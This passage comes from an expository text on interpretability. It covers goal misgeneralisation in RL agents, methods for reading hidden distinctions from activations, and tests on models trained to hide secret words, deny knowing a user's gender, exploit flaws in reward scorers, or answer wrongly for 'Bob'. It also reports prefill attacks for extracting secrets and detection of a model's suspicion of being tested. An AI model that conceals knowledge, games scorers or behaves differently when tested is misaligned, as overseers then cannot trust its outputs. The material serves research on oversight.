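Training on a goal changes w until the goal's value reaches a fixed level, which is about 1.43 with Brown and Young's fitted parameters. The matrix S determines how much of the increase goes to each feature. The fitted parameters are enough to predict what happens to an agent that learns to reach a red diamond and then a red cross. For simplicity, all latent variables start at zero and each stage runs to completion.

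| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

After the first stage, a red cross has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The second stage has to add only 0.83, and about a third of that goes to red. The cross shape therefore ends at 0.36, compared with 0.97 in an agent trained on the red cross alone. The diamond shape's value hardly changes, because nothing in the second stage penalises it.

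In this simplified calculation, the old goal even has a higher value than the new one, 1.67 against 1.43. If the agent met both objects and reached one of them, under this model it would choose the red diamond 56% of the time. The reward in the second stage cannot correct this because the red diamond never appears there.

In 79% of cases, the full model correctly predicts which of two objects an agent reaches more often. A version that uses only the last training stage does so in 72%, so the earlier stage matters. A version that ignores the order of the stages does almost as well as the full model. The order can change an individual agent's preferences a lot, but it explains little of the variation across the whole set of agents.

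The model has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, so it is unlikely to have simply memorised their choices. But Brown and Young fitted it to choices alone and did not examine any activations. Each network has 4.8 million weights, and the study does not show that any layer stores ten such variables. Here, "the agent values crosses" summarises where the agent goes. They also trained each agent with only one seed, so some apparent effects of training history may be accidents of a particular run, though averaging over many related agents reduces this risk.

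### An actor and a critic that disagree

The agents in these studies have an actor output that chooses moves and a critic output that estimates value. The critic's estimates help determine how the actor changes during training, but the outcomes to which the critic assigns high value may not be the agent's goal.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates of future reward were also much higher near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them.

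The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so if the actor were heading for whatever the critic valued most, it should have stopped there. It ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor seemed to have learned to move right, and the critic to value being at the wall.

Both tendencies earn full reward when the wall is solid and the coin lies beside it. If someone found a representation of "near the wall" inside this network, and changing it changed the critic's estimate, that would show that the network uses the representation, but it wouldn't show where the agent goes.

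### Eleven channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the activations of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. After training, the researchers placed it anywhere in the maze.

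In 5,239 runs through mazes where the agent had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the top-right corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Its choices were not random, since three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most informative, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9%. The agent was more likely to go for cheese near the corner, where cheese had been during training.

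Mini and colleagues also report that the agent is more likely to go to cheese that is closer in a straight line, even when the walk is equally long. An agent that had learned to maximise its reward would respond only to the number of steps. The evidence for this effect is weaker. Removing straight-line distance from the prediction lowered its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. In 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, the fitted effect was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

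A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, divided into 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels while moving the cheese and found 11 in which a patch of positive activations moved with it.

To test whether the agent used these 11 channels, the researchers ran the network on maze B and copied the channels' activations into its run on maze A, replacing the original values. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is somewhere else in B, the agent in A should act as if its cheese were there.

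Across 200 mazes, swapping in channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The location of the cheese therefore affects the agent's choice through these channels, but they also carry other information that affects it.

Mini and colleagues got a less striking result when they averaged the change in move probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. The change averaged 1.26% when the replacement activations came from mazes with randomly placed cheese and 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Many squares have only one sensible exit, so the average may hide large changes at a few forks. Still, the researchers acknowledge that the effect was weaker than it should be if the channels encoded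 only the cheese's location.

### Redirecting the agent

If positive activations in these channels mark the cheese's location, adding one should attract the agent to an empty square. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often walked to the corresponding place instead of the real cheese, though in other mazes the edit did not attract it.

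To measure this more systematically, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct move at each of the n steps to the target. Taking the nth root allows a fair comparison between short and long routes. If the probabilities on a four-step route are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, P is about 0.68.

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These averages include both squares the agent reached easily and squares it rarely reached. The edits made the agent more likely to reach targets at every distance from its usual route to the top-right corner, but distant targets remained harder to reach.

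Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. An online post by the same team, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that setting all of channel 55 to zero reduced cheese-seeking reliably but only slightly. When a network represents the same fact in several places, a researcher who deletes one representation and sees little change could wrongly conclude that the agent does not use that fact.

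The team also tried a cruder edit that needed no search for channels. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, both times with the agent at its starting square, and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector as the agent moved through the maze made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Random changes of similar size instead made its behaviour partly incoherent, so the effect did not come from disturbance alone.

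### Belief about the cheese or motive to reach it

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal, but the same results could mean that the channels only record where the cheese is and later layers turn that location into moves. In that case, changing the channels would change where the agent goes without changing what it pursues.

The experiments with the cheese vector favour this second reading. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. Adding it did not change how often the agent turned towards the cheese. If the vector represented how strongly the agent was motivated to seek cheese, adding it should have made the agent do so more often, which was possible because the agent often passed cheese by. If the vector represents the presence of cheese, adding it would change little when the agent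 can already see the cheese. A vector taken from one maze also failed to work in others unless the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, as would be expected if the vector held information about a place.

However, some evidence suggests that the network may have several processes that each pull the agent towards cheese under slightly different conditions, rather than one shared map of the cheese. Each channel may be part of one of these processes. Editing channel 42 attracted the agent only in certain parts of the maze, whereas editing channels 55 and 88 had similar, broader effects. Tracing influence through the network also indicated that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently.

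One could also question the contrast between editing a belief and editing a motive. Any motive in a network has to consist of simple operations that turn information into moves, and the information about where to go is part of that mechanism. On this view, editing the location alters the motive, because it changes what the agent is attracted to. This is a reasonable way to use the word "motive", but the distinction still matters in practice, because the two kinds of edit have different effects once the agent uses the same fact for more than one purpose.

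In training, the cheese network only needed the cheese's location in order to reach it, so "the cheese is on the left" and "go left" had the same consequences whenever the cheese mattered. These two interpretations are therefore confounded for the researcher, just as the reward didn't separate "yellow" from "line".

A different agent could help show whether the trace of the cheese's location is a belief or directly attracts the agent. Suppose researchers train an agent to reach the cheese when the maze has a blue background and to avoid it when the background is grey. They then find the trace of the cheese's location and move it from the left corridor to the right. If the trace is a belief, the agent should go right on a blue background and avoid the right corridor on a grey one. If the trace directly attracts the agent, the agent should go right on both backgrounds. Editing the trace of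 the background colour should switch the agent between seeking and avoiding the cheese without changing where it acts as if the cheese is.

The existing network's critic allows a rougher test. If editing channel 55 changes a belief that the actor and critic share, then moving the marked location closer to the agent should raise the critic's estimate of future reward. An unchanged estimate would be hard to interpret, because an actor and a critic can follow different features, as they did in the coin agent.

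Mini and colleagues identify a possible motive that does not depend on cheese. They altered a maze to open a path to the extreme top-right corner, then subtracted the network's activations for the original maze from those for the altered one to get a "top-right vector". Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the corner. They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises that priority. But the two mazes also differ in layout, so the vector might instead encode that a path to the corner is open. If the vector were a simple measure of priority, subtracting it would be expected to make the agent avoid the corner, but it did not.

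### Several targets and plans

An agent that needs more than one kind of object gives observers more evidence of what it pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained such an agent in a maze of keys and chests. They rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up one key, but not for picking up keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, while in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

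The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though half of them were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Evidently the agent pursued keys whether or not it needed them to open chests. During training, it had needed every key.

The agent must have distinguished keys from chests to act, although keys earned no reward. Its behaviour does not show whether it represented how many keys it needed. It might not have, or its attraction to keys might have overridden that representation. Probing for the number of unopened chests minus the number of keys held, then editing any representation found, could distinguish these cases.

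An agent that plans can also represent its future moves. In 2025, Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They fitted linear probes that predicted, for each square, how the agent would later step onto it and which way it would push a box off it. When they edited the agent's activations along the directions the probes had found, the agent changed its route to match.

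A trace like "push the box left from here" is part of a plan, not a belief about the present position or a lasting goal. Editing it can send the agent along a worse route to the same marked squares. A further test for a goal is therefore to edit the trace of the target and see how the agent's planned pushes change. If they change to suit the new target, the edited trace was guiding the plan. If the agent takes one different turn and then carries on as before, the researchers probably edited only a step in the plan.

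### Whether anyone can read goals from a network

A more general objection is that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for anyone to recognise it by inspecting their internals. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. For example, swapping two channels in a layer, along with all the weights connected to them, does not change a network's behaviour. The channels in a 128-channel layer can be ordered in more than 10²¹⁵ ways, so the weights for "go to the cheese" have no standard arrangement to look for.

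The orderings all describe the same computation, but trained agents can also differ in what they compute. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents reached the yellow line equally well using the red channel or the green one. A program trained to recognise goals from the weights of many agents would have to handle both kinds of variation, and it might learn signs of a goal that hold only for the agents in its training set.

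The same internal pattern can also serve different goals. An agent that seeks cheese and one that avoids it would have the same map of where the cheese is, but their later layers would use it differently. A probe that decodes the cheese's location from the map therefore cannot show whether the agent seeks or avoids the cheese.

Interventions offer a partial answer because they identify a trace by its effects. Mini and colleagues could replace the activations in candidate channels and see whether the agent acted as if the cheese had moved. They did not need to know in advance which channels the network would use or how it would encode the cheese. The same test would work on a network that used other channels or many more of them, and it would make an agent that avoided the cheese move the opposite way.

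But this answer depends on having a candidate representation to edit and on testing it in situations that can distinguish between possible targets. The team found its 11 channels by eye, in a network whose layers preserve the layout of the maze, and it missed other traces of the cheese. A successful edit also wouldn't settle what counts as the target. In a maze that contains only yellow lines, moving the trace of the line could redirect an agent that relies on red and an agent that relies on green in the same way. The difference would appear only if someone put a red or green object in the maze.

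## How to find a distinction inside a network

Mini and colleagues could find their 11 cheese channels by eye because each channel had the same layout as the maze. In a language model, each layer may produce several thousand activations for every word, and a distinction such as safe versus dangerous doesn't correspond to positions on a grid, so researchers can't find it by eye. They need a more general way to search, and ways to tell when its results are misleading.

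### The search in five steps

Suppose again that raters score a chatbot's medical answers only for politeness, and researchers want to know whether its activations separate safe doses from dangerous ones.

Researchers start by writing pairs of answers that differ only in the dose. Both answers in a pair are equally courteous, so the raters would score them alike. If every dangerous answer contained a larger number, the search could succeed just by detecting large numbers. The pairs should therefore cover drugs with very different safe ranges, since ten milligrams is a deadly dose of some drugs and a negligible dose of others.

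Next, researchers run the model on every answer and record its activations at several layers and positions, such as the full stop at the end. The choice of layer and position affects what they can find. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a language model to give hints about the word "smile" without saying it. Traces of the word were strongest around layers 30 to 37, often at small words such as "a" and "the".

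Researchers then fit a reader, which is any method that turns activations into an answer. They fit it on some drugs and test it on others, preferably in answers with a different style. They also need the usual probe controls, such as random labels and an untrained baseline, and a separate set of examples for choosing which layer and position to read. If they instead test a reader on 200 answers at each combination of 30 layers and 20 positions, and report the best of the 600 results, a reader that only guesses will score about 61%, assuming the results are independent.

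A successful reader shows that the distinction is decodable. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers change the trace from safe to dangerous and ask the model whether the patient should take the tablets. If the model relies on the trace to answer such questions, it should now advise against taking the tablets.

Finally, researchers check what else the edit changed. The model should still name the capital of France, write grammatical sentences and tell the patient that a glass of water is fine. If it warns the patient about everything, the edit probably made it more cautious in general. Researchers also make a random change of the same size to estimate how much disruption to expect from any edit.

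Methods differ mainly in how they obtain the reader, and in how much the researchers must already know about the distinction.

### Labelled examples

A linear probe needs a label, safe or dangerous, for every answer in its training data. The *difference of means*, a simpler method that uses the same labels, is the average of the activations for safe answers minus the average for dangerous ones. Mini and colleagues computed their cheese vector as a difference of this kind, from a single pair of mazes.

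The two methods can choose very different directions. In an earlier example, an unpenalised probe put 20 times as much weight on a direction the network ignored as on the one it used, because such a probe divides each direction's covariance with the property by that direction's variance. With equal numbers of examples on each side, the difference of means is proportional to the covariance alone, so it would put 500 times as much weight on the used direction as on the ignored one.

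A penalised probe's direction approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. The difference of means may decode less accurately, because it makes little use of small but reliable differences. But it should often be the better starting point for an intervention, since the network itself would need very large weights to use them.

### Unlabelled contrast pairs

Nobody can label a hidden distinction, so Burns, Ye and colleagues tried using logic instead of labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two statements must be true, but the method isn't given the correct answer.

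The model reads both statements, and the researchers record its activations. The most obvious difference between them is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". They then fit a linear probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average over all questions of

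(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every statement, so the second term favors probes that give one of the two statements a probability near zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
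| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get its final answer. In the top row the average is 0.85, which means "Yes". The row below has the same loss but the opposite answer, so the method sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which helps the method slightly. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle show which group is true without labels.

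Across five models and ten sets of questions, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones. This reduced the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. In UnifiedQA, at least, the method was therefore not just predicting what the model would say. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so those models could not be used for the same test.

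Burns and colleagues expected few properties other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2023 that other properties can also achieve a low loss. Any property can if it holds for exactly one statement in each pair and a probe can read it with confidence. One example is "most people would give this answer". Suppose the best probe for popular opinion gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the best probe for truth gives 0.8 and 0.2. Both pairs add up to 1, but the losses are 0.0025 and 0.04, so the search will return the probe for popular opinion.

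The property "a rater would approve this answer" fits the loss as well as truth does, so a search for truth could find approval instead. Researchers could separate the two with questions that raters get wrong, but someone would have to know the right answers, so the method would need labels after all.

### Searching without naming the distinction

Unlike the methods above, clustering doesn't require somebody to have thought of the distinction first. Yang and colleagues used it to recover ten image classes from a network trained on only five labels, though they had to supply the number of classes. In a language model, the largest clusters would probably reflect topic, language and format, and examples from both sides of a subtle distinction could easily appear in every cluster.

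A *sparse autoencoder* looks for many directions at once. It is a second network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates each set of activations h as

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant and the strengths a₁, a₂, … are never negative. A common version minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …). The penalty λ makes most of the strengths zero, so each input activates only a few directions, called features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise.

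This training objective can also miss a distinction. The hidden states of the red and blue triangles ended up 1.6 apart. If half of the triangles are red and λ is 0.1, a feature that switches on for red adds an average penalty of 0.1 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.08. Without the feature, the best guess is the midpoint, which has a squared error of 0.8² = 0.64, so including the feature lowers the total loss. After weight decay had reduced the gap to 0.08, the same feature would add a penalty of 0.004 and reduce the squared error by only 0.0016. The autoencoder would then have a lower loss if it ignored colour, even though a linear probe could still read colour perfectly in the absence of noise.

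The features also have no labels. To label one, a person or a model looks at the inputs that activate it most and writes down what they share, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. A label that fits those inputs may not fit new data.

There may be thousands of features to look through. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ranked them by

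average activation × log(1 / density)

where density is the share of ordinary text that activates the feature. A feature with an average activation of 2 that responds to half of all text scores 1.4. One with an average of 1 that responds to a thousandth of all text scores 6.9, so it ranks higher despite being weaker.

Even a good ranking cannot find a feature that the autoencoder never learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) studied a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score chatbots, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but it didn't reveal the idea that connected the model's odd habits, which was that scoring systems have such flaws.

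### Asking a second model to describe the activations

Instead of a list of features, a second language model can give a description in ordinary English. An *activation oracle* receives another model's activations together with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the model under study on about a million examples. The oracles learned to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. To insert a recorded activation vector v, the researchers add it to the oracle's own activations h at a placeholder in the question:

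h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so vectors from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

An oracle might only reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as an ordinary chatbot could if given the text. It would then resemble a probe that computes a property on its own. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a name. With openly available models, the oracle correctly named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training. The sentence did not contain the answers, so reconstructing it would not have helped. However, the fine-tuned models answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time. Either the oracle missed most of the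 facts the models had learned, or processing a name brings few of those facts into the activations.

Oracles also answer when they have little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked one for the secret words of models like the one that hid "smile", and it was right 46.6% of the time. They then drew ten answers for each case and kept the cases where at least eight agreed. The oracle was right in 94.3% of those, but they made up only 19.4% of all cases. The filter therefore discarded more than half of the right answers, and it can't remove errors that the oracle makes consistently.

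Some oracles answer "No" to almost every yes-or-no question. In a test for flattery, one such oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its score for "Yes" relative to "No" still separated cases with flattery from cases without it, with an AUROC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on specific classification tasks and found that these oracles did no better than linear probes. An oracle is therefore most useful when the question is too open-ended for labels.

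A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't require the researcher to choose a question in advance. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation vector h in words, and another, the reconstructor, uses only that description to produce an estimate ĥ of the vector. Training rewards both models for a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that theirs explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance. This share is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the mean vector.

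This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another model, and the readable style persisted. But the verbaliser makes false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Given a text about Korean history, it might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Its claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several positions in the text.

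A distinction that accounts for 0.1% of the variance can also disappear from the description with almost no effect on the reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports signs of this loss. Descriptions contained more information about a book's historical period and about methods of solving mathematical problems early in training than later, even though reconstruction kept improving. Adding a reward for true claims in a short final stage made the descriptions more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague.

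Their tests also provide some of the clearest evidence that descriptions can reveal what a model does not report. They chose three properties that help predict the next word but that chatbot training probably doesn't teach a model to state: a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, read either the text or descriptions of its own activations from 4 to 8 places in the text. It identified the properties more accurately from the descriptions than from the text for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

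The descriptions were less useful for explaining the model's mistakes. Bazzani and Mossing tried to use them to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements made this easier. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

### What patching and steering can establish

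In *activation patching*, researchers run a network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. For example, Mini and colleagues swapped channels between mazes. In *steering*, researchers add a chosen vector to the activations, such as the difference between the mean activations on two sets of inputs.

If patching changes the output, the copied activations carried something that affects it, but they may also have carried a lot besides the distinction of interest, as the cheese channels did. If patching changes nothing, the network may still use the distinction through a second trace or at another layer.

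Patching only one direction can produce an effect that ordinary inputs never would. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, and the output copies it. The network doesn't use colour, but a probe along the diagonal (1, 1) reads colour perfectly because the two activations sum to 1 for red and −1 for blue. If researchers patch only that direction, replacing red's value with blue's, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, −1). The output changes from 0 to −1 because the patch gives the second activation a value it never has on ordinary inputs. Patching both activations gives (−1, 0), and the output stays at 0.

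Steering has a similar weakness, because a large added vector can push a network into states it would never otherwise reach. A convincing experiment therefore compares several strengths, uses random vectors of the same length as a control, and tests a specific prediction made in advance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried steering Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, as it completed a rhyming couplet about a rabbit. They edited the verbaliser's description to refer to a mouse, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". But the added vector might only have made mouse-related words more likely, without changing any plan.

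A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one with it. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Odd answers became more common than under random steering, and every answer was still a number. Because the edit did not mention odd or even numbers as answers to give, this is better evidence that the model used a trace of what the formula rewards. But the original behaviour was fragile and apparently did not occur when the researchers ran the same model through its public interface.

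The researchers also tried to patch the whole reconstructed vector into the couplet. This failed on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model in which earlier research had located the layer that plans rhymes. It may have failed on Opus because they patched the wrong layer.

### Tests on models with known secrets

Researchers can compare methods fairly only on models whose hidden knowledge they already know. Cywiński and colleagues trained 20 models, each to hint at a different secret word, and then tried to recover the words. One of their internal methods, the *logit lens*, takes the activations of an earlier layer and turns them into word probabilities using the model's final step.

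| Method | Models whose word it found in at least one of 10 attempts | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial questions | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before the game | 15% | 2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, best guess | 35% | 16.5% |
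| Sparse autoencoder, best guess | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, any of five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, any of five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The internal methods beat direct questioning, but a second model that simply read the hints beat their best guesses.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues extended the comparison to two more kinds of secret. One set of models followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. Another set gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then guessed each secret with help from one method at a time.

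For the encoded instructions and the user's gender, the best methods needed no access to activations. When researchers began the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message, the guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time. Internal methods helped less. When a model refused to answer, its activations contained little information about the secret, because the model could refuse without retrieving it.

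For the secret words, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders did best. Training had strongly suppressed the English word in the model's output but left traces of it inside the model. This suppression blocked the attack that worked elsewhere, beginning the answer for the model, though the attack worked noticeably better when the researchers asked for the word in another language. The internal methods gave the guesser almost no help when run on the original models, which had not yet learned any secrets, so the useful signal came mainly from the secrets themselves. The exception was the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

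Karvonen and colleagues later tried activation oracles on the same kinds of models. The oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The gap for secret words may partly reflect the choice of prompts, since the logit lens had scored 16.5% with different ones.

Training required these models to learn their secrets. A model can't give good hints about "smile" unless something in it depends on the word, so the training objective scored the distinction. The benchmark therefore tests the tools but can't show whether networks also learn distinctions that training doesn't score. It may also be too easy, since an unscored distinction could leave a weaker trace, or one that the network doesn't use at all.

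### When only the easy cases have labels

A pharmacist can check every answer about doses, but nobody can check every night at the diamond vault. Guards can label ordinary nights and clumsy break-ins, but they need a reader for the nights when a thief fakes the camera's view perfectly, and they can't label those.

On the nights the guards can label correctly, the diamond is there exactly when it appears to be, so those labels can't separate a probe that tracks the diamond from one that tracks appearances. Labelling errors favor the second probe. Suppose a thief fooled the guards on 10 of 1,000 labelled nights. The probe that tracks the diamond disagrees with 10 labels and scores 99%, while the one that tracks appearances scores 100%. Choosing the probe with the best score therefore selects the wrong one, and more labels from the same guards will not change this.

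Researchers can prepare for such cases by testing the reader where they know the answer. They can sort questions they can check by difficulty, fit a reader to the easy ones and test it on the hard ones, as some have done with truth in language models. They can also tamper with the camera themselves on 50 nights, keep those nights out of the reader's training data, and see whether it detects the tampering. A reader that tracks appearances would fail every time. But a reader that passes may still miss a deception the researchers did not think of.

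Researchers who cannot check any case can at least test whether the readings move in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when looking for signs that Opus 4.6 represented being tested. They took descriptions of its activations at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, both conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 actual evaluations, including seven evaluations in which the model never mentioned being tested.

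The researchers then steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the number of flags rose or fell as predicted. When they rewrote test questions to seem more realistic, the number fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise. The rewriting also removed features of the text that are typical of tests, so this result alone can't show whether the method detects a belief about being tested or only a trace of those features. The flags also don't measure how strongly the model holds such a belief. In one evaluation that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model openly said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged.

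## What language models know beyond their feedback

Pre-training rewards a language model for learning many distinctions that don't affect its later ratings. For example, if raters score medical answers only for politeness, the difference between a safe dose and a dangerous one doesn't affect the score.

Training on feedback might erase a distinction that the feedback doesn't capture, or it might leave the distinction in place and change only what the model writes. In either case the model could give a polite answer with the wrong dose of a drug, so its output alone doesn't show which happened. Researchers have tried to find out by training models to give wrong answers and then looking for the right ones in their internal representations. They have also compared models' claims with a separate measure of their beliefs.

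### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and wrongly when it contained Bob. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions, each with its own systematic error. In one set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another, he takes the largest city in a region to be its capital. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, producing 96 "quirky" models.

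They then fitted linear probes to activations from Alice's prompts, where the model's upcoming answer is also the correct one, so a probe could learn to track either. On Bob's prompts, where the model goes on to give the wrong answer, probes in the middle layers usually still predicted the correct one. Some probes in later layers predicted the model's output instead.

The choice of layer therefore matters, and the researchers had to make it without looking at Bob's prompts. They chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, they would use the first layer to reach 0.88.

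They expressed the results as the share of a gap that a probe recovers:

share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts sets the ceiling, and a probe fitted to Bob's answers in Bob's prompts sets the floor. The best method, a probe that takes each question with both possible answers attached, recovered 89% of the gap between them when the researchers moved it from Alice's prompts to Bob's. In a harder test, they fitted probes to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87, and the best method reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. Contrast-consistent search, which needs almost no labels, recovered 54%.

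The researchers fine-tuned the models lightly, changing the weights only through small added matrices. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%, with the largest model left out of both figures. Heavier training may leave less to recover, though a difference this small could have other causes.

Fine-tuning rewarded the quirky models for the correct answer whenever Alice appeared in the prompt, so the training objective did depend on the truth in those prompts and helped the models keep their knowledge. A probe fitted to Alice's prompts might also be detecting "the answer for Alice" rather than "the true answer". Mallen and colleagues fitted other probes to Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts, where these probes did not follow the model's output either. They take this as further evidence of knowledge that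 does not depend on the name in the prompt. But it could also mean that the models partly compute both answers every time and select one late in the computation, in which case a probe will find whichever answer its labels pick out.

The researchers also built an alarm that needs no examples of Bob. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case fell from that pattern. With the best probes, the alarm separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It worked less well on the three sets where the models had barely learned Bob's errors, which suggests that it responds at least partly to the change in behaviour rather than only to the name "Bob".

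Quirky models have since become a standard test. *MechELK* (2026) uses them to evaluate a search based on sparse autoencoders, on models of up to 70 billion parameters. It also counts false alarms, where the method reports hidden knowledge that the model doesn't have. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report what the first one leaves out. The persona answers in plain words, but it is also trained, so it could learn to report what its trainers expect to hear.

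### Real and faked diamonds

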